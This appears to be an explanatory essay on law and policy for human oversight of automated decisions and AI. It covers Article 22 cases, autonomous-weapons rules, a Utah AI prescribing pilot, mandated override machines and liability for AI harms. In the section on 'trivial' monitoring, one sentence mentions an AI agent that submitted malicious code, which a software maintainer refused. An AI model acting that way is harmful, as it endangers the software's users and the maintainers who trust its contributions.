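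The clearest breach is to have no human reviewer at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million, which Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) calls the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the authority examined the years 2018 to 2022 and said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

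People who review decisions in name only are harder to regulate. In their guidance, European regulators require more than "a token review" and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated and banks used to decide on loans. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so the score may still fall under Article 22 even when a bank clerk signs the refusal.

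A court can't conclude that a reviewer is a token one just because they rarely disagree with the machine, since the machine may usually be right. Checking whether the reviewer catches planted errors would be a better test, but Article 22 doesn't require employers to do this.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may take significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review now helps to determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply, and is also one of the safeguards that data-protection law can require.

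The first function has the odd result that the special safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. For example, someone denied a benefit by a machine can demand that a human review the case, but these rules don't give that right to someone denied by an official acting on an AI recommendation.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older duty could fill this gap. Under this duty, officials must take reasonable steps to get the information that a decision requires. British courts applied it in the 1970s, after an education secretary ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The courts ruled against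 him, partly because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. Huq would extend the duty from the facts of a case to the machine, so that an official who relies heavily on a risk score for visa applicants, for example, should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable for that purpose.

This is a proposal about how courts should apply the duty. It would also leave officials much discretion, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. But officials can do what it requires before the first case arrives, while they still have time to read the test results.

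The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for stricter law, including a dedicated AI law, a single regulator, and prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. In the blog post *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission, practical power and time to act on their view. The committee's standard is demanding, since even the doctors who judged heart sounds before seeing the machine's advice often gave up correct answers afterwards.

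### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop. DiNapoli, writing in 2026, treats the directive's January 2023 text as current policy.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons but regulates them. Developers must test them realistically, operators must have training and controls they can readily understand, and senior officials must normally approve a weapon before development and again before use. Some weapons don't need this approval, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

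Human judgment about an attack can come much earlier than human control over it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and destroy any enemy radar it finds. The commander has judged that the valley contains no civilian radar and that an hour is short enough for this to remain true. No person selects the individual radar or approves the attack on it. American officials can describe this as an appropriate level of judgment, while many supporters of "meaningful human control" would want somebody to be able to call the drone back.

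The directive also leaves out much of the military's AI because it covers only weapons. Israel's Gospel system recommends targets to human analysts and, according to press reports, produces them faster than the armed forces could attack them. DiNapoli finds no public US rule for a similar system unless it is part of a weapon. The US Army has tested three programs that could work in sequence. The first gathers information, the second finds threats and works out their coordinates, and the third matches each target with a weapon. None is a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover them, although together they may determine most of what a person later approves.

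A 2024 White House framework forbade agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models it used, disagreed over whether a supplier could set limits beyond the government's own rules. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and held that a supplier should not set military policy. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The two sides could not easily use Directive 3000.09 as a compromise, because it permits the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

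Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Their expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single military power can block a result that most states want. One proposal would require human control of weapons, another would ban weapons that lack it, and a third would require only careful testing and legal review. The United States has long resisted a standard of human control, which it has tended to equate with manual control.

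States also disagree about what the control would consist of. DiNapoli compares four definitions, from campaign groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the think tank CNAS. All except the CNAS definition require that a person be able to intervene after the weapon is activated. CNAS requires informed decisions, sufficient information, and proper testing and training. At least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that may fire before a person can stop a particular shot, so a strict rule on intervention would affect existing weapons too.

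### What the critics propose instead

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. As Crick summarises it, Green argues that these policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that this can create false confidence in a flawed system. Green would move the main check from the individual reviewer to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

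For example, a city that wanted to score families for the risk of child neglect would have to test whether social workers notice wrong scores. It would not be enough to say that social workers may overrule the scores. The proposal fits public agencies, which can publish their plans and wait. It would be harder to apply to a secret military system, or to software that its supplier changes every month.

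Crootof and colleagues think that lawmakers add people without deciding what they are for. They list nine roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those affected |
| Accountability | Carry legal responsibility or blame |
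| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something, or represent other people and human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users |

A person may do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a nurse who explains a program's diagnosis to a frightened patient may protect the patient's dignity without being able to tell whether the diagnosis is right. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should choose the person's role, provide what that role requires, and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Their approach explains why a single standard such as "human in the loop" fails, but it makes rules longer and requires lawmakers to admit when a person is there mainly to take the blame.

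DiNapoli would drop the concept of the loop from military policy and require meaningful human control in choosing and attacking targets. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test the system, operate it, and supervise it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but stays close to a neighbour's child.

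DiNapoli argues that people can control machines that process more data, and faster, than they can, just as a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. The comparison helps only where the person can recognise a bad result. A conductor can hear a wrong note, but a commander may have no independent way to tell that a program has picked the wrong house.

His definition may also be too broad. If testing alone counts as control, a weapon that nobody watches may qualify. DiNapoli acknowledges that this resembles James Baker's view that a human is always in the loop because somebody wrote the code. The ICRC doubts that control during development can make up for a lack of control when a weapon attacks. The definition therefore needs to limit what a weapon may do on the basis of its testing, for example by area, type of target and length of time.

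### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

A pilot scheme in Utah shows how a rule can change a person's role as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the state began to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

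In the first stage, the physician is in the loop. In the second, the physician can't prevent a prescription but may still be able to phone the patient before a cream does much harm. The same review schedule would be far more dangerous for a drug that can kill with the first dose. Later review is therefore acceptable largely because the list of treatments is short.

The numbers show how much the state can learn. Suppose the AI gives one patient in 200 a treatment that they should not have, and that physicians recognise every such error. The chance of seeing at least one is

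1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

in the first 100 patients, and 92% in the first 500. If physicians notice only half of the errors, the second figure falls to 71%. A clean record over 100 patients is therefore weak evidence, and a record that depends on physicians who have come to trust the system is weaker still.

Weekly samples are mainly useful for catching a sudden change. With 20 prescriptions in the sample, a fault that affected one patient in 20 would have a 64% chance of showing up in the first week, and one that affected one in 200 would have less than a 10% chance. A state that wanted stronger protection could make each stage depend on results as well as patient numbers, for example by returning to full approval after a serious error.

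### Laws that put machines in the loop

Legislators have also required machines to check people, usually after people made fatal mistakes. In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then passed a law that led to collision-avoidance systems on American airliners. In 2008 a train driver near Los Angeles who had been sending text messages passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress required many railways to install positive train control, which stops a train if its driver doesn't slow down in time.

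| Machine | Where the law requires it | Can the person overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | US airliners with more than 30 seats, since the end of 1993 | The crew flies the manoeuvre, but should follow the machine over the controller |
| Positive train control | Main US lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous goods, since the end of 2020 | The driver can prevent the automatic braking by slowing in time, but can't simply cancel it |
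| Automatic emergency braking | All new cars in the EU, since July 2024 | Yes, and the driver can switch it off, but it comes back on when the car next starts |

These laws give machines different amounts of authority. An EU driver can overrule the machine, but has to make an effort to do without it. A train driver heading for a red signal can't overrule the machine, which does little harm because a stopped train is usually safe. An airliner can't stop in the air, so collision avoidance needs a rule that both crews will follow, as the Überlingen collision showed.

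The United States also issued a rule in 2024 requiring automatic braking on new cars by September 2029. Carmakers' representatives challenged it in court. One of their objections was that the standard, which requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, would be hard to meet.

Together, these laws are evidence that the law does not always favour human control. Lawmakers have required machines that override the person in narrow emergencies where people are known to fail. The machines are mostly simple, and none of the laws describes them as teammates.

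### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers.

DiNapoli applies the idea to the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew steered by touch screen and did not realise that control had passed to another station on the bridge. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, though he pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. The NTSB, which also investigates ship accidents, found that the design of the steering system had made such errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing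 the system is known to have faced consequences.

The operator in the 2018 Uber crash pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The company reached a settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* when they conclude that the law failed to hold it accountable in any form. But a company can pay a settlement as a cost of business, which is a lighter consequence than the operator's criminal record.

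The operator was watching a television show, so she was also at fault in a way that the *McCain*'s confused crew was not. Elish's idea is compatible with blaming her, but it is unjust to blame only her when the company had chosen to use a single operator, disabled the car's built-in automatic braking and seldom checked the recordings.

### Does more human involvement make blame harder to assign?

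Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can calculate, to distinguish ways of involving a person. They treat the person as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. A question to the person counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change the set of possible results. They do not count the power to stop the program as a real query.

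| Arrangement | Real queries | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The program offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The program offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without a fixed limit | The program asks about times, stops and types of road as it works |

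If a program replaced 20 yes-or-no questions with a single list of every possible outcome, the list would have 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, and no driver would read it. Asking questions along the way lets people contribute knowledge they couldn't use at the end, and each question shows them something about what the program is doing.

Chiodo and colleagues interpret both the GDPR and the AI Act as requiring more than trivial monitoring, but as focusing mainly on what a person does near the end of the process. They want the law to encourage involved interaction. They suggest that in the SCHUFA case, a system that asked a bank's staff questions during the assessment might have kept them from simply following the score.

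The drawback is that responsibility becomes harder to trace. For example, a program might refuse a loan if a reviewer marks either the applicant's income or their address as unverified. If the reviewer wrongly marks both, correcting only one error would not change the refusal. With ten more questions, some of which the program chose because of earlier answers, the record would explain the refusal better than a bare score would, but it might not show who caused it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

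Their definitions are precise, but they argue for the trade-off in words rather than proving it mathematically. Good records can reduce the trade-off. If the program always gives the same result for the same answers, an investigator can rerun it with one or two answers changed. This is much harder when a language model writes different questions each time. Simpler arrangements also make responsibility easy to assign, but not necessarily fairly. The Uber operator was doing trivial monitoring, and Elish warns about how easy it is to blame someone in that position.

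The label "trivial" can be misleading, too. The software maintainer who refused malicious code from an AI agent could have stopped the harm with a single "no". A refusal also matters a great deal when the decision is whether to fire a weapon. Chiodo and colleagues accept that more questions give the reviewer more chances to tire. Designers should therefore ask questions where the person has knowledge that the machine lacks, rather than simply ask more of them.

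Courts have dealt before with harm that had several possible causes. Some workers who had breathed asbestos while working for several employers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 Britain's highest court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that AI cases could use the same principle. If a developer created 60% of the risk, a hospital 30% and a doctor 10%, they would pay £60,000, £30,000 and £10,000 of £100,000 in damages. But if the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would not receive its £60,000. Parliament soon reversed the rule for mesothelioma and let victims recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers.

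### Who answers when a machine overrules a person?

Billings held that people should not be responsible for what they have no authority over. If a machine takes authority away from a pilot or driver, responsibility should move to whoever gave the machine that power, which could be the manufacturer that set its limits, the operator that maintained its sensors, or the regulator that approved it.

The two 737 MAX crashes partly followed this pattern. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian crash. Prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

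Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a government-authorised company is responsible instead. When the system asks the person to take over, they have a set period to do so before responsibility returns to them. Under such a law, the Uber operator's position would depend on whether the car was approved to drive without her attention, and a test car that relied on her to watch the road would not have been.

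A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets injured people claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a case is too complex for a claimant to prove the defect, a court may presume that the product was defective. This helps someone injured by a machine that brakes or steers when it shouldn't.

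It is harder to decide who is responsible when a machine could have overruled a person but did not. A car without automatic braking may be legal to sell in one decade and illegal in the next. Once such systems are standard, a company that switches one off, as Uber did with Volvo's, has to explain why. But designers may build machines that take over too often if they fear liability for every failure to act, or that wait too long if they fear liability only for needless takeovers.

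Companies can also use contracts to move the cost of a failure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful AI developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The committee would place duties on every company in the supply chain, according to its role and the seriousness of the risk. The government's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, took a different position in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), saying that existing liability law applies to AI as it does to other technology.

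DiNapoli gives an example of how responsibility might be divided. A commander orders a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the area was full of men in blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the people who gave the order. If the drone misidentified a yellow hat as blue, the fault may lie with those who designed and tested it. If the drone could never distinguish the two colours and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with those who trained the operators. An investigator can separate these cases only if the drone has recorded its sensor data, the target description it was given and when anyone could still have stopped the attack.
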